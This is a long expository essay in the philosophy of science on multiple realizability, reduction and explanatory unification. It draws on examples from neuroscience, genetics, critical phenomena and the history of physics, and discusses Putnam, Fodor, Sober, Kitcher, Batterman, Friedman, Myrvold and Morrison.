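Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that things with enough in common to share interesting laws are probably not different realizations. He used corkscrews as an example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different ways of removing a cork, because both metals are rigid enough and nothing else about them matters. A corkscrew with a single lever and one with a pair of wings do work differently, but Shapiro argued that there may be little to say about both except that they remove corks. He called such shared laws "numbingly dull".

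Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned this into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two things realize the same kind differently only if they meet four conditions:

- One science puts them in the same kind.
- Another science puts them in different kinds.
- The differences affect how they do whatever puts them in the same kind.
- The differences go beyond the ordinary variation among members of that kind.

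Polger and Shapiro conclude in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that the supposed fact of widespread multiple realization cannot justify the independence of the special sciences, "because there is no such fact".

By this standard Fodor's own example looks doubtful. People hoard both silver coins and good tobacco because they would rather keep the more valuable thing. If the reason is the same in both cases, silver and tobacco are like steel and aluminium, and Gresham's law is not multiply realized. If Fodor insists that any difference in material counts, then the laws of physics are multiply realized too, since a gram of lead and a gram of feathers both obey the law of gravity, and economics is no longer special in this respect.

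Fodor can still answer that mass is a physical kind and appears in physical laws, whereas being the more valuable coin is not a physical kind. All cases of hoarding share a preference, and a reductionist would have to find a physical kind that matches it. The example of money therefore depends on the older question about minds and brains.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999) that philosophers use a coarse standard to compare minds and a fine one to compare brains. A philosopher counts human hunger and octopus hunger as the same because both animals look for food, but counts their brains as different because of details in the tissue. If the philosopher compared the hungers in as much detail, they would differ too, since the animals want different foods and find them in different ways. Many brains would also count as alike under the coarse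 standard. Neuroscientists have learned much about human vision from macaque monkeys, which would be surprising if the two species saw by quite different means.

Sungsu Kim replied in *Testing Multiple Realizability* that this was the wrong sort of evidence. Humans and macaques inherited their visual systems from a common ancestor, so the similarity does not show that vision has to work that way. A fair test would look at brain traits that evolved separately. This seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks the macaque evidence settles the matter, and it is why the octopus remains such a good example. But the octopus eye, which Putnam mentioned as strikingly similar to ours, also shows how hard the test is to carry out. Mark Couch points out that octopus and primate eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light in different ways, so they respond to different stimuli at different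 speeds. Whether the two eyes perform the same function therefore depends on how precisely that function is described.

John Bickle looked for a molecular mechanism of memory that different species share. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of chemical signals, ending in a protein called CREB, to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. The similarity is impressive in such distant relatives, but it does not provide a bridge law for memory. Liver cells also use CREB, to help control sugar production, so the molecules alone do not make a memory. Neuroscientists also have to specify which cells the signals act in and how those cells are connected.

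### Rewired ferrets and simulated lobsters

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested how far one part of a brain can take over the work of another. They operated on newborn ferrets, whose nerves from the eyes are still growing at birth. They removed some of these nerves' usual targets and cut the pathway that carries signals from the ears to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The nerves from the eyes then grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, and that part passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

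In one of two experiments published in 2000, Sur's team measured the activity of this rewired cortex. Many of its cells responded best to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells that responded best to similar angles lay close together, though the arrangement was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex. In the other experiment, the team rewired only one hemisphere. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, showing the light only to the normal hemisphere. When the team later showed the light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the spout for light. The ferrets could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired pathway, but only if the stripes were coarser than the finest a normal ferret can distinguish.

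So tissue that normally serves hearing can support a kind of vision, and a bridge law that tied vision to one place in the brain would be false. Polger and Shapiro still treat the ferrets as evidence against multiple realization, because the rewired cortex came to resemble visual cortex, and where it remained different, the ferrets saw less well. The experiments do not settle whether vision needs this organisation, since the researchers did not find good vision without it. The ferrets' choice of spout also does not show whether their experience was like ordinary seeing.

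Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) studied a much smaller circuit, which drives the rhythmic movements of the lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in three groups, one after another, about once a second. The researchers built a computer model with three cells, one for each group. They used five or six versions of each cell and five or six possible strengths for each of the seven connections between the cells, and simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

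| Result of the simulation | Number of circuits | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All circuits | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three cells fired in the right order | About 4 million | 20% |
| The rhythm also matched real lobsters on 15 measured features | About 450,000 | 2% |

Some of the successful circuits produced almost identical rhythms even though their cells and connections differed greatly. No single set of values is necessary for the rhythm, so a bridge law that equated the rhythm with one set would be false. But about 98% of all the circuits failed to match real lobsters. This fits Block's expectation that the laws of nature allow several ways of doing a complicated job but rule out most others.

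Real animals vary too. In 2006 Marder's group reported that the same identified neuron could let certain ions through two to four times as readily in one crab as in another. Polger and Shapiro could still classify this as ordinary variation. All the simulated circuits have the same three cell types and wiring, and the same equations explain the rhythm in each, as a reductionist would want. A stomach rhythm is also very different from a mental state such as hunger or pain.

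Two of these circuits may do the same thing under some conditions but not others. In 2012 Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues warmed the equivalent circuit in crabs. It kept its rhythm across the temperatures the animals usually encounter. Above about 23 °C the rhythm broke down, in different ways in different crabs.

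## Can a higher-level explanation be better than a physical one?

Fodor's case against reduction depends on whether physicists can find bridge laws for words like "money". Putnam's argument would work even if they could. In his 1975 essay "Philosophy and Our Mental Life", he claimed that a physical account of an event may be complete and correct but still explain the event badly or not at all.

### A square peg and a round hole

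Putnam's example was a board with two holes, a square one 1 inch on each side and a round one 1 inch across. A cubical peg 15/16 inch on each side goes through the square hole with 1/16 inch to spare, but it doesn't go through the round one. Each face of the peg is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner (15/16 × √2), so its corners hit the rim of the round hole. Tilting the peg doesn't help. On its way through, it would at some moment have half its volume on each side of the opening, and any flat cut that halves a cube has at least the area of one face. A face of this peg has an area of 0.88 square inches, and the round hole has an area of 0.79.

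This explanation needs only some geometry and the fact that the peg and the board are rigid. A physicist could in principle start from the more than 10²³ atoms in the peg and calculate that it will stop at one of the holes. Putnam thought such a calculation would hide the relevant facts, size and shape, among irrelevant ones. A brass peg of the same size would pass through the same hole, although almost every statement about its atoms would be different.

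According to Sober's *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), Putnam did not care whether people call the atomic story a non-explanation or merely a "terrible" explanation. But he insisted that a more general explanation is objectively better, because scientists look for laws.

In a footnote, Putnam wrote that identifying mental states with physical ones would have no explanatory value in psychology even if only creatures made of ordinary protoplasm could have minds. Sober points out that in that case the psychological explanation would cover exactly the same creatures as the physical one, so Putnam would need a reason other than generality to call it better.

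### Too much detail, or none that matters?

Elliott Sober's main reply is that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Someone who says the peg fits the square hole because it is green is mistaken, since the colour has no effect. The atoms do have an effect, because they keep the peg rigid, whereas a cube of soft butter of the same size would go through the round hole with a push.

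Sober's medical example shows what a general explanation can miss. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂, which people encounter nowhere else. A woman who inhaled A₁ has developed lung cancer. By Putnam's standard, "because she smoked" is a better explanation than "because she inhaled A₁", since it covers more patients. But the risk for smokers in general is only an average:

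Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

The vertical bar means "given". If A₁ caused cancer in 20% of the smokers who inhaled it and A₂ in 4%, and equal numbers inhaled each, the average rate would be 12%, which is wrong for both groups. The two substances might also cause different tumours that need different treatments.

Sober concludes that generality and depth are both virtues of an explanation, and that no objective rule ranks them. He also suspects that many philosophers accepted Putnam's argument because they feared that a finished physics would make the other sciences redundant. He thinks this fear was unfounded. Doctors accept on the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and they would not have to withdraw that claim if they discovered A₁.

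Sober calls the choice between more and less detail a matter of taste. That seems right about which question people ask, but less so about what answers it. Someone may ask why this particular peg stopped at the round hole, and a complete account of its atoms would answer that, though at tedious length. Someone else may ask why pegs of this size stop there whether they are made of wood or brass. An account of one wooden peg's atoms wouldn't answer that question, regardless of anyone's taste.

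### Why genes on different chromosomes sort independently

In *1953 and All That* (1984), Kitcher made a similar argument about a real science. He compared classical genetics, which T. H. Morgan and his students developed by breeding fruit flies, with the molecular genetics that followed the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Oppenheim and Putnam had counted that discovery as evidence for reduction.

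Suppose a pea plant carries the variants A and a of one gene, and B and b of another. Each of its egg or pollen cells receives one variant of each gene, so there are four possible combinations: AB, Ab, aB and ab. According to Gregor Mendel's second law, all four are equally common. This is generally true if the two genes lie on different chromosomes, and cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, found out why. Before the plant forms these cells, its chromosomes line up in matching pairs. The members of each pair then move into different cells, and how one pair splits doesn't affect how the others do. A cell therefore has a ½ chance of receiving A and a ½ chance of receiving B, so its chance of receiving AB is ½ × ½ = ¼.

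Kitcher called this a pair-separation process. Suppose someone tosses a coin to divide a red card and a black card between two envelopes, then tosses it again to divide a king and a queen. This produces four equally likely combinations in the same way. It makes no difference what holds the pairs together or what separates them. Kitcher argued that such processes have nothing in common at the molecular level. A chemist who derived Mendel's law from molecules would therefore leave out what explains it and add a "welter of irrelevant detail". He denied that this is only because human brains are limited, since the derivation would omit the same fact even for a reader of unlimited intelligence.

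Kitcher accepted that biologists may also ask how the cell pulls its chromosomes apart, and that molecules may be relevant to that further question. But he thought that answering it does not improve the original explanation.

In *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics* (1990; reprinted in Sober's anthology *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, 2006), the philosopher C. Kenneth Waters objected that Kitcher had not described any variety in the molecular processes that separate chromosomes. Kitcher had mentioned pairs that gravity pulls apart, but gravity does not separate chromosomes in any known organism. Kitcher's examples therefore show only that a very abstract description of cell division also fits other processes.

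Waters added that classical genetics covers more than independent sorting. Genes on the same chromosome are usually inherited together, but paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments, a process called crossing over. Cytologists could say little more than that the chromosomes wrap around each other and swap pieces. In 1964 Robin Holliday proposed a molecular model in which two matching DNA molecules lie side by side, one strand of each breaks, and the loose ends join the opposite molecule. The crossing point can slide along the molecules before enzymes cut them apart. Biologists later found that a protein called Spo11 starts the process instead by breaking both strands of one molecule, but they still think the strands cross over much as Holliday described.

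Waters also predicted that molecular biologists would explain how chromosomes pair and separate. They have largely succeeded in explaining separation. A ring-shaped group of proteins called cohesin keeps the paired chromosomes together until an enzyme cuts it. Egg cells lose cohesin as women age, which probably helps explain why older mothers more often have children with an extra chromosome. Molecular details also explain some exceptions to Mendel's rules. Kitcher himself mentions the house mouse, in which a male with one copy of a variant called the t-allele passes it on about 95% of the time instead of half. Biologists later traced this to proteins that make sperm without the variant swim badly.

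Waters suggested that dominance would have suited Kitcher's argument better. A variant is dominant if a single copy is enough to produce the trait, and the term covers very different molecular mechanisms. The variant for round seeds in Mendel's peas is dominant because one working copy makes enough of an enzyme that builds starch. The variant that causes Huntington's disease is dominant because one copy makes a harmful protein. Still, Waters found it hard to believe that the classical account explains such cases better than the mechanisms do, and the pea example supports him. Calling roundness dominant is more general than describing the enzyme, but it hardly explains why the pea is round.

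Kitcher still seems right about his own example. Someone who asks why the four combinations are equally common needs to know that the chromosome pairs split independently, and the chemistry of cohesin adds nothing to that explanation. In *Beyond Theoretical Reduction and Layer-Cake Antireduction*, Waters (2008) later moved away from both camps and put more weight on how DNA had given geneticists new tools.

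### Knowing the laws is not enough

In *More Is Different*, the solid-state physicist Philip Anderson (1972) fully accepted the reductionist claim that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. He disagreed with some particle physicists who inferred from it that only people who study those laws do fundamental research. Even if scientists can reduce everything to simple laws, they may not be able to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Anderson arranged the sciences in a list much like Oppenheim and Putnam's, but denied that psychology is applied biology or that biology is applied chemistry, because each science needs concepts and laws of its own.

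Anderson's simplest example was ammonia. Chemists draw the molecule as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogen atoms. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for this pyramid and its mirror image, and the nitrogen can slip between the hydrogens and turn the pyramid inside out, which happens more than 20 billion times a second. A state of ammonia that stays the same over time is an equal mixture of both pyramids and has no top or bottom. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, also has a mirror image but never turns into it, so all the sugar that living things make twists the same way. Anderson called this broken symmetry. The laws are the same for both forms, but a large enough object stays in one of them, which a student who knew only the symmetry of the laws would not expect.

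Superconductivity is the ability of some cold metals to carry a current without resistance. Anderson reckoned that physicists had known every fundamental law they needed for 30 years before anyone explained it. The delay is good evidence that knowing the laws doesn't supply the right idea, which in this case was that electrons form pairs. It is not evidence against reduction in principle, since the eventual explanation was about electrons and atoms that obey quantum mechanics.

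### Why fluids behave like magnets

Physicists have also found cases in which very different materials follow exactly the same rule. Water at sea level boils at 100 °C. Under higher pressure it boils at a higher temperature, and the liquid and the steam become more alike, because the liquid is less dense and the steam denser. At 374 °C and about 218 times atmospheric pressure, the difference disappears. Physicists call this the critical point. Just below it, the difference in density between liquid and vapour follows a simple rule:

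*ρ*(liquid) − *ρ*(vapour) ∝ (1 − *T*/*T*c)^*β*

Here *T*c is the critical temperature, measured from absolute zero, and *β*, the critical exponent, is about 0.33. The difference in density therefore halves when the water comes eight times closer to its critical temperature. Carbon dioxide reaches its critical point at 31 °C but has the same exponent. Physics Today (1977) printed measurements on water, carbon dioxide, xenon and two forms of helium that lie on a single curve once each fluid has its own scale.

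A magnet loses its magnetism when heated to its critical temperature. Just below that temperature, its magnetisation fades according to the same kind of rule that fluids follow near theirs. For some magnets, the rule has the same exponent as it does for fluids.

| System | Exponent *β* |
|---|---|
| Flat magnetic layer, atoms point only up or down | 0.125 |
| Fluids such as water, carbon dioxide and xenon | about 0.33 |
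| Solid magnet, atoms point only up or down | about 0.33 |
| Solid magnet, atoms can point in any direction | about 0.37 |
| Older theories that ignore fluctuations | 0.5 |

Physicists call this agreement universality. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and on a symmetry, such as whether the atoms of a magnet can point in only two directions or in any direction. It doesn't depend on what the material is made of, so universality resembles multiple realizability.

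*Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman 2017) compares the case to rainbows. Facts about the drops in one shower may be needed to explain why its rainbow has particular bands, but listing such facts for every shower would not explain why rainbows look alike even though the drops differ. Similarly, a physicist could calculate the exponent separately for water, xenon and a magnet, get 0.33 each time, and still not know why the results agree.

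Physicists explain the agreement with a method called the renormalization group. For a simple magnet it works like this:

1. Represent the magnet as a grid of arrows that point up or down, where each arrow tends to line up with its neighbours.
2. Divide the grid into blocks of nine arrows, and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the nine do.
3. Shrink the new grid to the old spacing and work out how strongly the new arrows affect each other.
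4. Repeat.

Each round discards small-scale detail. At the critical temperature, grids that began with different forces between the arrows approach the same description, called a fixed point, which further rounds do not change. Fluids approach the same fixed point as the up-or-down magnets, and physicists can calculate *β* from how descriptions close to it change from one round to the next.

Some philosophers think that to explain why fluids and magnets have the same critical exponent, it is enough to say that they have the same number of dimensions and the same symmetry. Batterman answers that physicists also have to show why only these two features matter, and that the renormalization group shows this. He seems right, because fluids and magnets share many features, and physicists have to find out which ones determine the exponent.

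Batterman has also concluded that physicists do not derive universality from the bottom up. At the fixed point, arrows influence each other over unlimited distances, which is possible only in an infinitely large magnet. Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, replies that the infinite magnet is only an approximation that simplifies the mathematics. The method actually requires a material to look much the same at many scales, which physicists can explain from the behaviour of molecules. Near the critical point of a fluid, a molecule needs almost no extra energy to leave the liquid for the vapour, so bubbles can grow to almost any size. They scatter light, which turns the clear fluid milky. Because the bubbles contain huge numbers of molecules, the exact forces between two neighbouring molecules hardly matter.

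Franklin admits that this account is qualitative and that exact models of such bubbles are hard to build. Physicists have better quantitative evidence for magnets, where simulations of finite grids of arrows of various sizes also point to an exponent of about 0.33. *Explaining universality* likewise argues that the explanation need not involve infinite systems. So universality is a poor example of something that physics leaves unexplained. The renormalization group is part of statistical physics, and it starts from the forces between neighbouring atoms. But Franklin agrees with Batterman that it gives the best explanation of the shared exponent, and that nobody should replace it with an account of each fluid's molecules.

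### What physics could explain

Sober also found a reductionist conclusion in a premise that Putnam's and Fodor's followers usually accept, that the physical facts at a given moment determine all the other facts at that moment. Let *P* be a complete physical description of a smoker and her surroundings today, *M* everything that doctors, psychologists and economists could truly say about her today, and *B* some later event, such as her falling ill. If *P* guarantees *M*, then every case in which *P* holds is also a case in which *M* holds, and adding *M* cannot change any probability:

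Pr(*B* | *P* and *M*) = Pr(*B* | *P*)

Once all the physical facts are known, adding higher-level facts does not change the probability of an outcome, but physical facts can change a probability based only on higher-level ones. If a doctor knows only that a patient smokes, learning which carcinogen she inhaled may change her estimated risk of cancer from 12% to 20%. In this sense physics is complete and the other sciences are not. Sober calls this "reductionism of a sort" and does not try to prove the premise that physics is complete.

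The result has a limit that matters for the unity of science. If *B* is an event such as "she pays with a silver quarter", physicists would need a bridge law specifying which movements of atoms count as paying, just as Laplace's imaginary intelligence needed one for temperature. So if the physical facts determine all the others, physicists could in principle explain each event, but only once someone has told them which physical events to look for.

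The stronger claim, that the physical explanation is always best, fails for the peg, Mendel's four combinations and the critical exponent, because in each case the question is what different things have in common. Putnam's opposite ranking also fails, as the examples of the smoker and the house mouse show.

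## Does unifying more phenomena make an explanation better?

A wooden peg and a brass peg fail to fit through the same round hole for the same reason, which doesn't depend on what they are made of. Some philosophers have based a theory of explanation on cases like this. They hold that scientists explain phenomena by unifying them, which means accounting for many phenomena with few principles or patterns of argument.

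People can value unification without being reductionists. Darwin used natural selection to explain both the shapes of orchid flowers and the wingless beetles of Madeira, without deriving either explanation from chemistry. Unification depends on how few principles there are and how much they cover, so the principles can come from biology or economics as well as physics.

### Counting what scientists have to accept

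Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept". He began with the kinetic theory of gases. If physicists could derive only the gas law from the mechanics of molecules, he argued, they would merely have replaced one brute fact with another. But they can also derive the amount of heat it takes to warm a gas and Graham's law, which implies that hydrogen spreads four times as fast as oxygen. The same laws of mechanics also cover the planets and falling stones.

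Friedman preferred this account to two older ideas. One was that an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, but a falling barometer gives good reason to expect a storm without explaining it. The other was that explanations make strange things familiar, but most people are familiar with refrigerators and have no idea how they work, while physicists explain the familiar behaviour of light by much stranger things. On Friedman's account, the basic facts can be as strange as quantum mechanics, as long as there are fewer of them. This also answers the old complaint that science only replaces one mystery with another, since science may replace several mysteries with one.

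The difficulty is how to count. A physicist could join four laws with "and" and call the result a single law. Friedman tried to rule this out with the idea of independent acceptability. Two laws are independently acceptable if scientists could have enough evidence for one without already having enough for the other. He then defined explanation in steps:

1. A law is *atomic* if nobody can split it into parts that are each acceptable independently of the whole.
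2. The *count* of a set of laws is the smallest number of atomic laws that together are logically equivalent to the set.
3. A law *S* reduces a set *A* if count(*A* together with *S*) < count(*A*).
4. *S* explains another law if that law is one of the independently acceptable consequences of *S*, and *S* reduces the set of those consequences.

The gas law, Graham's law and the law about heating gases have a count of three. If we add mechanics, and treat it as one atomic law, the count falls to one, because the other three follow from it. If we instead add a single law that joins the three with "and", the count stays at three. Friedman also allowed a compound law to explain something if one of its parts does so by itself, since otherwise adding an irrelevant law would make a good explanation fail.

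Philip Kitcher found a flaw in this definition in 1976. If a law splits into independently acceptable parts, those parts are already among its consequences, so adding the law can't lower the count. Only laws that don't split this way, called atomic laws, can therefore explain anything, and each must do so alone. But scientists often need several laws at once. For example, if someone quickly halves the volume of the air in a bicycle pump, the pressure rises by a factor of about 2.6, not 2, because the air heats up. Physicists derive this from the gas law and the conservation of energy, for which they have separate evidence, so by Friedman's definition they have not explained it.

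Even Friedman's example may fail. Physicists need both Newton's law of motion and his law of gravity to derive the planets' orbits, but they can test the law of motion separately on colliding billiard balls, where gravity hardly matters.

### Using the same argument again and again

Kitcher kept the idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead of laws. He proposed this in 1981 and developed it in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). An argument pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling them, and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from those premises. The table shows a shortened version of a pattern he found in Darwin, filled in for two cases.

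| Pattern | Peppered moths near Manchester | The malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* in South-East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| The members of a group descend from a population in a certain environment | Woods blackened by soot | People taking the drug chloroquine |
| In that population, some had trait P and others did not | A few moths were dark | A few parasites could survive the drug |
| P helped its bearers to leave more offspring there | Birds overlooked dark moths on dark bark | The drug killed other parasites |
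| Offspring inherit P | Dark moths have dark offspring | Resistant parasites have resistant offspring |
| Enough generations passed, and no better variant appeared | Nearly 50 generations from 1848 to 1895 | Many generations |
| So almost all members of the group have P | About 98% of the moths were dark | Most parasites were resistant |

According to Kitcher, an explanation can't be judged by itself. It has to belong to the "explanatory store", the set of derivations that best unifies everything scientists accept at the time. A set unifies better if it yields more conclusions and uses fewer, more stringent argument patterns. A pattern is stringent if it strictly limits what can fill its blanks. Without the stringency condition, one pattern could explain everything: God wants X to happen, whatever God wants happens, so X happens. Kitcher used this example in 1981 to show that a pattern doesn't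 unify anything if it accepts any sentence.

He gave no rule for weighing the three virtues against each other. He hoped that when two sets of patterns have different strengths, scientists can always find a third set that has the strengths of both. He called this principle "O", for optimism, and admitted that he did not know whether it was true.

Kitcher also wanted to replace reduction, including Nagel's version with its bridge laws, with what he called explanation extension, in which scientists derive a premise of an earlier explanation. For example, chemists in the early nineteenth century could explain why water always contains hydrogen and oxygen in a weight ratio of 1 to 8. Its formula is H₂O and an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen atom, so the ratio is 2 to 16. They took the formula as a premise. Later chemists derived it from rules about how many bonds each atom forms,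 and then derived those rules from the arrangement of electrons in shells. Physicists in turn derived the shells from quantum mechanics. Kitcher thought scientists could extend explanations this way even where they can't define the older terms in the newer ones, so a reductionist and an opponent of bridge laws can both accept it as progress.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Any theory that treats explanations as derivations has trouble ruling out derivations that don't explain anything. If a flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun stands 30° above the horizon, the pole's shadow is 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This calculation explains the length of the shadow. We can also start from the shadow and calculate that the pole is 17.3 × tan 30°, or about 10 metres high, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height of the pole.

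Kitcher answered that scientists usually explain a thing's size by describing how it came into being and what has happened to it since. A flagpole is 10 metres high because somebody built it to that height and nobody has shortened it. The same pattern works for mountains, stars and animals. Explaining sizes from shadows doesn't work for anything in the dark. If we used only the shadow pattern, we would explain fewer sizes, and if we used both patterns, we would have one more than we need.

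A defender of the shadow pattern could reply that a pole in the dark would still cast a shadow if somebody lit it. Kitcher extended this reply to clear glass, which would cast a shadow if somebody painted it, and to an embryo's gut, which would cast one if somebody cut it out, unrolled it and lit it. He objected that these are many different properties joined by "or", and that patterns may only use groupings from which scientists can generalise. The dispute over jade was about the same requirement. The requirement is reasonable, but it means that unification alone does not settle the case of the flagpole, because scientists first have to know which groupings are natural.

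Eric Barnes raised a harder problem in 1992. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time. Astronomers can derive the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 from the positions and speeds of the sun, Earth and moon on 1 January 2026, or from those on 1 January 2027. Only the earlier positions and speeds explain the eclipse, since later events don't explain earlier ones. But if astronomers always calculated backwards, they could derive just as many conclusions from equally few and equally stringent patterns.

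Kitcher's theory seems to lack a rule that explanations must run from earlier to later, or from causes to effects. But he wanted to explain causation by unification, and wrote that "the 'because' of causation is always derivative from the 'because' of explanation", so he cannot use causation to decide which derivations explain.

The philosopher David Lewis raised a related worry, which Kitcher put as the question "What if the world isn't unified?" The real causes of things might be so varied that the most unified set of derivations would leave some of them out. Kitcher replied that there are no causal truths independent of our search for order. But few people who accept that smoking causes cancer would want that claim to depend on how neatly scientists can organise their other beliefs. It seems better to say that unification is one thing that makes explanations good, and that causes also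 matter.

### Does a unifying theory deserve more belief?

A unified theory may be pleasant to understand and still be false. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that unified models nevertheless have a practical advantage, because they often predict new data better. They relied on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. All data contain accidents, such as small errors of measurement. A model with many parameters, which are numbers that scientists adjust to fit the data, can also fit the accidents, and those will not recur. Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, scientists can correct for this on average by subtracting one point per parameter:

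score = log-likelihood − number of parameters

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. It is higher when the model fits better.

Suppose a biologist counts how often crickets chirp at different temperatures, 20 times in each of two meadows. She can fit one straight line to all 40 counts, which takes two parameters, a slope and a starting height, or a separate line for each meadow, which takes four. If the counts typically scatter by 2 chirps per minute around the true line, the log-likelihood is minus the sum of the squared errors divided by 8, plus a constant that is the same for both models.

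| | One shared line | Two separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of squared errors | 152 | 144 |
| Log-likelihood | −19 | −18 |
| Score | −21 | −22 |

Two separate lines always fit at least as well as one, but here the improvement is too small to outweigh the penalty for two more parameters, so the shared line scores slightly better. If the crickets in the two meadows behaved more differently and the shared line had a squared error of 168, its score would be −23 and the separate lines would score better. The biologist therefore doesn't have to assume that nature is simple, because which model scores better depends on the counts. But the score only estimates how well a model will predict more data of the same kind. She can learn little from it about hotter summers or other meadows, and a false model can score well.

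Wayne Myrvold connected unification with the probability that a theory is true. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), proposed that a hypothesis unifies two phenomena if it makes one of them informative about the other. For a hypothesis *h* and two pieces of evidence *e*₁ and *e*₂, he measured this by:

*I*(*e*₁, *e*₂ | *h*) = log₂ [Pr(*e*₁ and *e*₂ | *h*) / (Pr(*e*₁ | *h*) × Pr(*e*₂ | *h*))]

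Given *h*, the result is zero if the two pieces of evidence are independent and positive if each makes the other more likely. The degree to which *h* unifies them is this value minus the value calculated without assuming *h*.

*On The Evidential Import of Unification* (Myrvold, 2016) illustrates this with two reports that give identical lists of ten coin tosses. One hypothesis is that both reports describe the same ten tosses of a fair coin. Any particular list has a probability of 1/1,024, but the second list is certain given the first, so the formula gives log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. On the other hypothesis, that the reports describe two separate coins, it gives zero. Each list alone fits both hypotheses equally well, but together they favour the single coin by a factor of 1,024.

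Myrvold proved that this holds in general. If we measure support by the logarithm of how much the evidence multiplies a hypothesis's probability, then:

support from both = support from *e*₁ + support from *e*₂ + degree of unification

His main historical case was Mars, which now and then appears to stop and move backwards against the stars. According to Copernicus, this happens when the Earth overtakes it. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sun, so the Earth gains a full lap on it every 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years, which is how often Mars appears to move backwards. In Ptolemy's older system, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth. Astronomers can set the speed on the small circle separately, so they can't work out the 2.14 years from the 1.88.

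Ptolemy did tie the small circles to the position of the sun, which gives the same intervals. Myrvold replied that this was only one of many possible versions of the Ptolemaic system and that nobody had a reason to expect it beforehand, so it started with a lower probability.

Newton's argument for his law of gravity works in a similar way. Suppose that a single force from the sun acts on every planet and varies as some power *λ* of the distance. If a planet's nearly circular orbit turns by *p* degrees per revolution, then:

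*λ* = 1/(*p*/360 + 1)² − 3

The planets' orbits hardly turn, and for *p* = 0 the formula gives *λ* = −2, which is the inverse-square law. That law determines how a planet's orbital period depends on its distance from the sun. If each planet were subject to its own force, we could not use the steadiness of one orbit to infer anything about the others.

### Coincidence and common origin

Marc Lange objected in 2004 that Myrvold had measured the wrong thing. Einstein proposed that light comes in small packets of energy, which explained several puzzling experiments. Someone else might propose that light has no packets but, by coincidence, behaves exactly as if it did. Under either hypothesis, the result of one experiment is equally informative about the results of the others, but only Einstein's hypothesis traces the results to a common origin. Lange thought the experiments supported Einstein's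 hypothesis more.

Myrvold answered by adding a third hypothesis to the coin example, that there were two coins and their tosses happened to match. The identical lists raise its probability by a factor of 1,024 relative to the plain two-coin hypothesis. But it started out 1,024 times less probable, because such a match is so unlikely, so the two end up equally probable. The coincidence hypothesis is less probable than a common origin because it was improbable from the start, and a common origin needs no additional credit.

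Myrvold's arithmetic is right, and it shows that the evidence does not favour common origins as such. But the starting probabilities remain a difficulty. We can calculate how unlikely it is for coins to match, but not how unlikely it was that light would, by accident, behave as if it came in packets. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid report in *Unification and Surprise* that Thomas Blanchard proposed giving common-origin hypotheses a higher starting probability. Myrvold also rejects this.

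Castellani and colleagues prefer a different solution. In many cases scientists have good reason to doubt that any single theory could cover two very different sets of data. If somebody then finds one, the discovery is evidence that the correct theory is unified. If nobody can find another unified theory that fits, it also supports the one they have. The philosopher William Whewell stressed in 1840 how surprising it was that Newton's law explained all three of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which had seemed unconnected. The proposal also explains what is wrong with conspiracy theories. They trace many events to one hidden cause, but it is easy to invent such a story for almost any set of events, so finding one is not surprising.

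This seems a useful addition, because scientists treat an unexpected fit as a reason for confidence. But the surprise has to be well founded, and scientists who underestimate how many unified theories they could construct will be surprised too easily. That number is hard to estimate because it includes theories nobody has thought of.

### What happened in physics

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism is the most famous success. From his equations, the speed of electromagnetic waves in empty space depends on two constants that physicists can measure with electric charges and currents:

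*c* = 1/√(*ε*₀*μ*₀)

Maxwell used electrical measurements from the 1850s to calculate that electromagnetic waves would travel at about 310,700 kilometres per second. This was close to the measured speed of light, which Hippolyte Fizeau had put at about 314,900 and Léon Foucault at 298,000, so Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s and found that they reflect and bend as light does. Kitcher counts this as a gain in unification because physicists could treat their old patterns for optics and electricity as parts of a single pattern.

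Margaret Morrison drew a different lesson from Maxwell in her book *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000). In the early 1860s Maxwell imagined space filled with tiny spinning cells, with small wheels between them, and used this model to work out how electricity and magnetism affect each other. He later dropped the model and derived his equations with Joseph-Louis Lagrange's general mathematical method, which applies to a system without describing its inner machinery. The theory now covered more with fewer assumptions, but it no longer described how a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. Morrison argued that this is common, because the mathematics that lets scientists unify phenomena is often so general that it leaves out how they come about. She concluded that unifying and explaining are separate achievements, and that gaining one can mean losing some of the other.

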